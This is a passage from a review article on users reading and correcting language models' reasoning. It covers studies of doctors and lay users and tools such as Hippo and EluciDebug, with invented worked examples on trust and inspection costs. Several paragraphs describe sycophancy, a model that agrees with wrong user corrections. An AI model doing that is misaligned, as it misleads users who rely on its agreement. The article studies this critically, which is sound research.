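| Tool | Hints needed | Tasks not completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 1 | 9 minutes |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 | 11 minutes |

Participants felt more in control with both editable tools and found it easier to check the work and to step in and fix mistakes. But the number of hints and the time taken did not differ significantly, and too few people failed a task for a useful comparison.

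The high completion rate is weak evidence of how well people would do alone, because the experimenter told them what they had missed. In 31 of the 108 attempts, a participant declared a task finished when it still contained a fault. The participants were experienced Python users who knew their job was to find the model's mistakes. They received fewer hints with Stepwise, which might reflect a real benefit, but Stepwise also had the most unfinished tasks.

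Some participants' comments suggest why feeling in control didn't clearly improve results. When a user edited an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits there. Several participants therefore avoided early changes, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small change. Others wanted to see a result before they looked at any assumptions. But one participant said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas in chat they would "just go with it".

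Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived control and that later work should measure actual control. In their study, as in Schröppel's, people rated a display more highly but did not clearly do better with it. Asking users which tool helps them find errors is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they find.

### Doctors reading a model's reasoning

Experiments with doctors more often test how they use a model's answer than whether they can correct its reasoning. The doctor sees the answer with some kind of support for it and makes a decision, but can't change the reasoning or have the model try again.

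Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without a model. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with a chain of thought. The table compares the accuracy of radiologists who saw each format with that of the unaided group, and shows how often their diagnosis matched the model's. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

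| Format | Model's accuracy | Gain over working unaided | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the chain of thought produced a significant gain, and it also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. This conclusion fits the comparison with the list, which led radiologists to accept most wrong diagnoses, but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed wrong advice at least as often with the reasoning as without it.

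The advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to have had two other causes. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more readily when they came with a chain of thought. GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which could raise the accuracy of someone who simply takes its advice by up to five percentage points.

When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the chain had no significant effect. They note that this excludes cases where the model's help made a bigger difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, still favoured the chain of thought. The format may therefore have had its own effect, but the study provides little evidence that it helped radiologists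 detect errors. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so on these cases they would have scored higher by accepting everything it suggested.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. They answered first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after also seeing o1's analysis and reasoning. The list improved their scores significantly, but the reasoning added no further significant gain.

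If the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't change that. But the doctors always saw the list before the reasoning, and they may have been reluctant to revise an answer they had just given. A doctor who reads the reasoning first might use it differently.

Supporting material can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology a model's answers with cited sources, but no reasoning. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the model's answer and judged whether each source supported it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right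 ones to wrong ones.

Doctors who had been right when the model was wrong mostly gave up their answer if they thought at least one source supported the model's. Only 8 of these 23 doctors kept their answer, compared with 23 of the 25 who thought no source supported the model's. This doesn't prove that the sources misled them, because a doctor already inclined to believe the wrong answer might also have judged its sources more generously. But a chain of thought could mislead in the same way, since it also gives reasons for an answer.

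Some evidence comes from a randomised trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, in which general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE. The cardiologists found clinically significant false claims in 6.5% of its responses. In one case, it reported a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not explicitly mention. According to the paper, cardiologists identified most such claims, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often AMIE would also have retracted a true claim if questioned.

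### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. If the comparison group works unaided, the measured gain includes everything the model's answer contributes, so a good model can make almost any explanation look useful. Comparing reasoning with a bare answer removes much of that contribution, but not all of it if the model answers more accurately when it reasons, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists. Zhou and colleagues and Schröppel both compared one display of reasoning with another, so their results can help show how to present reasoning to people who will read it, but not whether those people would do better with the answer alone.

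The kind of error probably matters too. A planted error is usually one change to an otherwise sound solution, so it may clash with the text around it. When a model misreads a question, every later step may be consistent with the misreading. Llama 3.3 solves nearly all GSM8K problems, so the few it gets wrong are likely to be unusually tricky or badly worded, and may be hard for people too. These differences could help explain why Schröppel's participants missed so many errors while Zhou and colleagues' students found most of theirs.

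Participants also had reasons to expect mistakes that everyday users may not have. The students would soon have noticed that nearly every solution was wrong, and the data analysts knew they were responsible for finding mistakes. In everyday use, people may see many right answers before a wrong one.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that created this situation. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly.

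| Experience | With right suggestions | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have prevented any errors. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a bad suggestion.

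Experts can also benefit less from help. In Yu and colleagues' study, recently trained doctors and those from other specialties improved significantly with the model's list, but blood specialists, who had done well from the start, did not. A study of mostly beginners may therefore show larger gains from good advice and more damage from bad advice than a study of specialists.

Length could plausibly explain Schröppel's result, but not all the others. Zhou and colleagues' displays presented the same solutions in different ways, with far less than a threefold increase in text. The chains of thought shown to radiologists averaged 189 words, three times as long as the plain diagnoses, yet the radiologists did best with them. The lists of five diagnoses were slightly longer, at 209 words, and helped least. The purpose of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. A doctor can compare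 the single argument in a chain of thought with the scan, whereas a list offers her five diagnoses to choose from and may lead her to stop looking for others.

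## Does correcting the reasoning make trust more accurate?

After correcting an answer, a user has to decide whether to accept the new one and how far to trust the model's later answers. Correcting the model once might make her more or less careful.

Researchers usually measure reported trust by asking people to rate statements such as "The system performs reliably" on a seven-point scale. They measure reliance by whether people act on the model's answers, such as by accepting an answer or changing their own to match it. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the model's correct answers and reject its incorrect ones.

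People's reported trust in a model can differ from how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people answered research questions with a language model, once using an ordinary interface and once using an interface that showed the claims in the model's answers beside the evidence. They reported significantly less trust in language models with the second interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. Several participants were short of time and did little editing, so they may have had doubts they didn't act on.

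### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table shows an invented user's decisions before and after she comes to trust the model more.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 74 |
| After | 63 | 7 | 24 | 6 | 69 |

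She now accepts 87 answers instead of 68, but makes five fewer good decisions. If she accepted every answer, she would make 70 good decisions, slightly more than she does now.

With a better model, the same change in her behaviour would help. If the model's accuracy is $a$, and her acceptance rate rises by $\Delta_r$ for right answers and $\Delta_w$ for wrong ones, her share of good decisions changes by

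$$a\,\Delta_r - (1-a)\,\Delta_w.$$

In the table, $\Delta_r$ is 0.10 and $\Delta_w$ is 0.40, so the change helps if the model is right more than 80% of the time. The most useful experiments report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, because an overall score depends partly on how many wrong answers the researchers chose to include.

### Control makes people more willing to use a system

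People often refuse to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control over the forecasts would change this. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and earned more for better predictions. The researchers told them about a statistical model and said its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

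When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when participants could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% of those with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct an error of 17.5, so people evidently wanted some control over the result but cared much less about how much.

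In these experiments, people who could adjust the model made better forecasts because more of them used it, and using it improved forecasts. But participants decided whether to use the model for all 20 forecasts before making any of them. Their choice shows whether they were willing to use the model, but not whether they could tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. Letting people edit a language model's reasoning might similarly make them more willing to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

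The effect also seems to persist after people have seen some errors. In a third experiment, people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Dietvorst and colleagues report that those who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model superior, and more likely to choose it again.

### Correcting mistakes can lower trust

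Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite. They had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds. Boxes marked where a system had supposedly detected a face, but the researchers had drawn them.

Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that these corrections would update the system between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right. The corrections didn't actually affect the system. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

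People who made corrections reported less trust and gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, whether it was improving or getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and so makes the mistake easier to remember. People who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their corrections than those who saw it stay constant, but the change in accuracy had no significant effect on trust.

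The groups differed in both what they did and what they believed would happen to their feedback. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these factors in a study of 107 people, with the system's accuracy held at 80%. Believing that the system would update made no significant difference. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, but they did not trust it significantly less. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless claim that corrections lowered trust. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 data, so the study was not an independent replication.

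The 2026 paper adds two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program displayed the five words that most affected its decision, and some participants could replace them with better ones. Doing so had no significant effect on trust. In both experiments people thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing a machine's mistakes than redrawing a box does. That may be right, but the text experiments also showed everyone an explanation, which the first experiment did not. The evidence that making corrections lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

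### Explanations with and without a means of correction

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and corrections independently in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email with a program that labelled each message "hockey" or "baseball". Half saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some participants could correct the labels, some could suggest better words, and some could do neither. One experiment used a weak program (76.5% accuracy) and another used a strong one (94.4%), each with 180 participants.

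With the weak program, explanations lowered trust and being able to give feedback raised it. People who saw an explanation but could not respond to it were the most likely to expect the program to be frustrating (73%, compared with 48% of those who saw an explanation and could suggest words). With the strong program, explanations alone had no clear effect on trust, but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the program less than people who neither saw an explanation nor suggested words.

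Some of this looks like accurate trust. The highlighted words often made little sense when the program was weak, and people who saw them rated it lower. People also trusted the strong program more overall, rating it 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the weak one.

The two studies measured different things, so the finding that feedback raised trust doesn't necessarily contradict the face-detection experiment. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that their feedback would be incorporated into the program after the session, then asked whether they would trust it with their boss's email. Participants who had suggested words rated the weak program's accuracy lower than those who had given no feedback, much as the people who redrew boxes had done. They may have thought less of the program they had seen but expected their feedback to improve it.

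Their optimism was partly justified, since the weak program's accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words when the researchers later applied the feedback. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the weak program to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. One wrote that it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it". A user who points out an error to a chat assistant could easily make the same assumption, although the correction may last only until the conversation ends.

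All these experiments used simple or simulated systems that made one kind of prediction and couldn't argue back, apologise, or agree with a user who was wrong. The results suggest what might happen with current language models, but people may react differently to a system that talks.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Early work with language models found that well-written explanations easily persuaded people. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with a language model or a search engine. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong.

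*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured this. (This is a different team from the one that searched for faulty steps using a model's probabilities.) They gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in 2024. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

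| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of that reduction.

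People rated the justification almost the same when an explanation supported a right answer (5.52 on a seven-point scale) as when it supported a wrong one (5.51). Explanations also made people less likely to question the assistant. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with one. This is a problem for any method that depends on users objecting, because an explanation may satisfy them before they inspect it.

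Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and three questions are very few, but the result suggests that people can use a fault in the reasoning when it is obvious enough.

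Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference.

### Showing the full trace

A reasoning trace is longer than these explanations and reads more like someone working through a problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such traces affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The participants were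 in five groups of 25.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so their verdicts improved. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. That description better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

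However, each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 verdicts, so a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be chance, and the true margin is wider because each person gave several verdicts. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers from the trace and from the one-sided argument are that large. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers seven points less often, which is promising but needs a larger study to confirm.

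Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the material had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Feeling that one has followed the reasoning therefore does little to protect a user from misjudging the answer. The one-sided argument received the highest share of favourable ratings, 83.0%, even though a different model wrote it afterwards and it could not have shown how the answer was reached.

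Seeing reasons mainly made people more willing to accept right answers, both in this experiment and in Kim and colleagues', and also among the radiologists who read GPT-4's chains of thought. This is useful, particularly when the model is accurate, but users who want to correct a model need help with its wrong answers.

### What correction adds to reading

Correcting a step gives a user evidence that she can't get by reading, because she sees how the model responds. The value of that evidence depends on how readily the model agrees with her. Let $q$ be the share of her corrections that are right, $s$ the share of right corrections that the model accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. When the model accepts a correction, the probability that the correction is right is

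$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)w}.$$

Suppose 70% of her corrections are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 corrections it accepts 63 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so its agreement should raise her confidence only from 70% to 78%. If it accepted just 10% of wrong corrections, its agreement would raise her confidence to 95%. A model that accepts everything gives her no information about whether she is right, however pleasant the exchange. (These figures are invented, and even a right correction does not guarantee a right final answer.)

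A successful correction should affect a user's view of the model in two ways. It shows that the model made a mistake, which is a reason to check its first answer to the next question on a similar subject. It may also show that the model can use good information, which is a reason to take its revised answers more seriously. A single trust rating combines these effects, so a user who has learned the right lesson might report more trust, less trust or the same amount.

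None of the experiments described here isolates how correcting a language model affects people's reliance on it. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues showed people answers they could not correct. Schröppel found no significant difference in trust between two layouts of the reasoning, but people could send corrections with both. The face-detection experiment comes closest to comparing corrections that work with corrections that fail, since accuracy rose for some participants and fell for others, but it measured what people said about the system, not which of its results they would accept.

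In a direct test, one group would read a model's reasoning and another would correct it. For the second group, the researchers would decide at random whether a correction fixes the answer, has no effect, or leads the model to apologise and then repeat the error. Everyone would then judge a new set of answers, some right and some wrong, without being able to look them up. Some of the new answers should depend on the corrected fact and others should not. If a model apologises for dating Hubble's launch to 1992 and then uses 1992 again, a user has good reason to reject its next answer about the telescope's age, but much less reason to reject its answer about the population of Brazil.

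## How should a tool for correcting reasoning be designed?

ReasonDiag marks faulty steps but doesn't let users change them, which several people who tried it wanted to do. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had earlier presented a design method that allows this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects the program by changing those same reasons.

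Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be sound (true of the program itself) and complete (leaving out nothing the program uses), but they also warn against overwhelming the reader. Users should be able to make corrections directly on the explanation and undo them. The program should always act on these corrections and show what each one changed, even if the effect is small.

### Correcting a mail sorter

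They tested these principles with EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball. It estimates how likely each word is in each kind of message. If word $n$ occurs $F_{nc}$ times in the messages about topic $c$, the estimate is

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x (p_{xc} + F_{xc})},$$

where $p_{nc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1. A user who thinks a word should count for more drags its bar upwards, which raises $p_{nc}$. Suppose she adds four imaginary occurrences of "ice" to four real ones. Once the real count reaches 40, four more would hardly matter, so EluciDebug raises the imaginary count to 40 as well. Her correction keeps its influence as more messages arrive.

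In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes making the sorter as accurate as they could. It started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Of the 77 people, 37 could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see the explanations and add, remove and adjust words.

| | Labels only | Labels and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
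| F1 gained per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 from the labels alone, using every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the sorter (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With word corrections, each action improved the sorter more, and the sorter ended up more accurate. But EluciDebug started with only ten words, to keep the explanation short. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the sorters on the labels alone, with no limit on words, the labels-only group's F1 rose by 17 points. The group that had also corrected words now scored 0.87 from its labels alone, slightly above the 0.85 it had scored before with labels and corrections together. The corrections had partly made up for a weakness that came from keeping the program simple enough to explain. They were still useful when labels were scarce, since the labels-only group never did better after the same number of actions.

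People who saw the explanations also understood the sorter better, mainly because they noticed the less obvious words that affected it. Few of them understood that the number of messages in each folder mattered too. Although the explanation showed this, the group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on that part of the test, so making an explanation complete doesn't help with the parts people skip.

### What changes with a long trace

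A language model's reasoning trace makes each principle harder to follow.

| Principle | In EluciDebug | With a long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Shows the words and weights the sorter uses | The text may not reflect what produced the answer |
| Complete | Lists every word the sorter can use | The full text may run to hundreds of steps |
| Not overwhelming | Starts with ten words | A summary leaves steps out |
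| Actionable | The user drags a bar | Many products hide the trace |
| Reversible | Unlimited undo | Regenerating may not bring back the old text |
| Honoured | Corrections keep their weight | The correction may be wrong |
| Incremental | Arrows mark each change in confidence | One edit can rewrite everything after it |

Completeness and brevity already conflicted in EluciDebug, and they conflict more in a tool for correcting reasoning. Making each step self-contained can worsen the conflict by adding length, as in Schröppel's structured answers, which were three times as long. A tool can show an outline first and open the original sentences on request. The outline should link to those sentences so that the user can check whether a mistake is in the trace or only in the outline.

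The advice to always honour corrections needs the most revision. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a system that seemed to ignore it. But they were designing for personalisation, where the user is the authority on what she wants. She can be wrong about a fact such as Hubble's launch date, and a model that accepts every date she types is sycophantic. A better rule for factual corrections is to acknowledge every one and show whether the model adopted it, with the evidence on each side, so that the user can see that even a rejected correction was considered.

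### Hippo's tree of topics

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, the editing interface that Deep Interaction narrowly outscored. DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace, and GPT-4o sorts it into topics and subtopics. For a question about where to go for spring break, a topic on types of traveller might branch into beach destinations and then into less crowded beaches. Hippo displays the topics as a tree, one node at a time, and finishes each branch before starting the next.

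In Hippo, the user can rewrite a node, delete it along with everything beneath it, regenerate it, or add a new one with her own prompt. She can also pause the display or collapse a branch into a summary. When she finishes, a model writes the answer from the edited reasoning. If she points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the nodes whose meaning matches it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that those nodes caused the sentence.

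An early version of Hippo stopped at every node for confirmation, and people lost patience. In the later version, GPT-4o picks nodes where the user's preferences or experience might matter, such as one with a question about her budget. Hippo stops at those nodes, and she can answer or skip. It also filters out questions that nearly repeat an earlier one.

A tree of topics suits choosing a holiday better than correcting a deduction, because it groups sentences by subject and doesn't show which steps rest on a false premise. If a user changes Hubble's launch year in one node, another node may still contain the old answer, 33. Pang and colleagues don't describe a stage that finds and updates such nodes. ReasonDiag's premise maps are imperfect, but they would better show what else needs to change.

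### What the Hippo study measured

Sixteen people used both Hippo and a plain version that showed the same kind of reasoning in editable text. The questions were personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who are in cognitive decline but refuse help. Participants then rated both versions out of seven.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
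| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |

Four other ratings, including satisfaction with the answer and willingness to use the system again, did not differ significantly. A strict correction for testing nine ratings would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, and only the first two differences in the table would meet it.

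Both versions allowed editing, so the higher rating for control suggests that permission to edit isn't enough. One participant knew they could edit the plain text but said "I don't know where to start". Even with Hippo, people rarely changed a node unless it contained a question, though everyone answered at least some of the questions. But one participant said that when a model needed so much confirmation, "I just felt that the model is not that good".

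The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether people reasoned better or caught more errors. Pang and colleagues say they don't claim greater accuracy, and they didn't analyse how the model responded to feedback. The rise in confidence is therefore not clearly a good thing. Seven people said they read the final answer more cautiously after using Hippo, and seven said they read it less cautiously.

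### Which steps to show, and how

Each reasoning step should contain one claim that a user can reject by itself. "Hubble launched in 1992, 33 years before 2025" contains two, so a user who corrects the year also has to notice that the 33 is wrong. But splitting a trace this finely produces many more steps. Showing section headings first, and the sentences under them on request, would limit how much the user has to read, but she might miss a mistake if the heading gives no hint of it.

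The case for laying out reasoning as a graph is weaker than Hippo's ratings suggest. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, interactive text had about two-thirds of the graph's advantage over plain text in helping people find faulty steps. Those solutions were short, and a graph of a long trace has many more lines to follow. Showing the trace as text, with a small graph of the selected step's premises, seems a safer default than graphing the whole trace.

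The tool could also show only the steps that most need checking. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) recommends drawing attention to steps with high uncertainty or high impact. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because a model may state a wrong launch year without expressing doubt. Relying on it can also lead to useless questions. When a neuroscientist asked Hippo how the brain consolidates memories, it stopped at a node where the model was "a bit fuzzy on the mechanisms of reactivation". He didn't feel like giving input there, because that point didn't confuse him.

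Even a well-chosen selection may save time without preventing more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presented an interface that showed a task's requirements and the system's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

### When inspection is worth the time

Whether a user should inspect the reasoning depends on what a mistake would cost her. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers that her inspection fixes, and $f$ the share of right answers that it spoils. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and her time costs $C$, inspection pays when

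$$L\,[\,pd - (1-p)f\,] > C.$$

The table applies this to a user whose time is worth \$30 an hour. She can read only the flagged steps, which takes two minutes and fixes 40% of wrong answers, or the whole trace, which takes ten minutes and fixes 60%. Either way she spoils 1% of right answers. (All these figures are invented.)

| Answers that are wrong | What she reads | Cost of her time | Inspection pays if a mistake costs more than |
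|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Flagged steps | \$1 | \$32 |
| 10% | Whole trace | \$5 | \$98 |
| 2% | Flagged steps | \$1 | Never pays |
| 2% | Whole trace | \$5 | \$2,273 |

With the less accurate model, reading everything is better than reading nothing if a mistake costs more than \$98. It is better than reading just the flagged steps only if a mistake costs more than \$200, because reading the other steps takes eight more minutes, costs \$4 and fixes just two more answers in every hundred.

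With the more accurate model, reading the flagged steps lowers accuracy, even ignoring the time it takes her. For every 100 answers, she corrects 0.8 wrong ones and makes 0.98 right ones wrong. As models improve, preventing bad corrections therefore becomes more useful than finding a few more faults. For example, a tool could ask for a source before it replaces an answer.

### Timing, scope and undo

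Several of Hippo's participants wanted to edit after the tree was complete, or after they had read the answer. Waiting lets them see whether the model corrects itself, and avoids the loss of accuracy that a late interruption can cause. But the model may then spend minutes building on a mistake they noticed at the start. A stop button is easy to add, but the tool shouldn't depend on people watching. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that oversight tools generally assume users have the time and motivation to inspect carefully, whereas a person waiting for an agent has only a brief, unpredictable gap.

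The designer also has to decide which answers a correction should affect. EluciDebug applies each correction to all the mail, which suits a tool that sorts messages. In a chat assistant, a correction to Hubble's launch year should carry over to later questions, but an instruction to count only full years may apply to just one. If corrections affect only the current answer unless the user saves them, some users will have to repeat themselves, but saving every correction would carry mistakes into later answers. Showing the user the exact sentence to be stored lets her restore a missing condition or a "perhaps" before she saves it.

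A tool can easily undo a single edit if it keeps the old text. Undoing is harder when corrections build on one another, because if a user makes three corrections and then withdraws the first, the other two may no longer make sense. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tools discarded the later edits, which can make people reluctant to change early steps. Keeping each version as a separate branch would preserve those edits, but the user would then have several versions to compare. A record of who made each correction, when and why, like the one TEIRESIAS kept for new rules in the 1970s, would help the user choose between them.

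### Editing a plan before an agent acts

Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Their mistakes can have effects outside the conversation, so it makes sense to let users correct a plan before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent went along, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

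| Task | Plan at the start | No involvement | Edit plan | Supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Card repayment | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
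| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step, which few people did. In the alarm task, editing damaged a plan that was already right. Experts also rated the plans significantly lower after editing on all three tasks that had started with a correct plan.

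One reason may be that people removed details the agent needed. They deleted steps 394 times and added steps only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They also asked for an undo button, which might have let them restore some of the good plans.

Checking an agent's plan can't replace checking its actions. Among 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 still had the wrong outcome. Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen that mistake in the plan.

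Involvement didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust. In all four groups, only about half of these judgements matched the experts' ratings. That measure is slightly too strict, since the "faulty" card-repayment plan worked 78% of the time without help. But the currency plan never worked unedited, and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

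The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, and acted only in a simulation. A stronger agent would presumably make fewer mistakes, so users would have less to correct and more good plans that a careless edit could spoil.

### Magentic-UI

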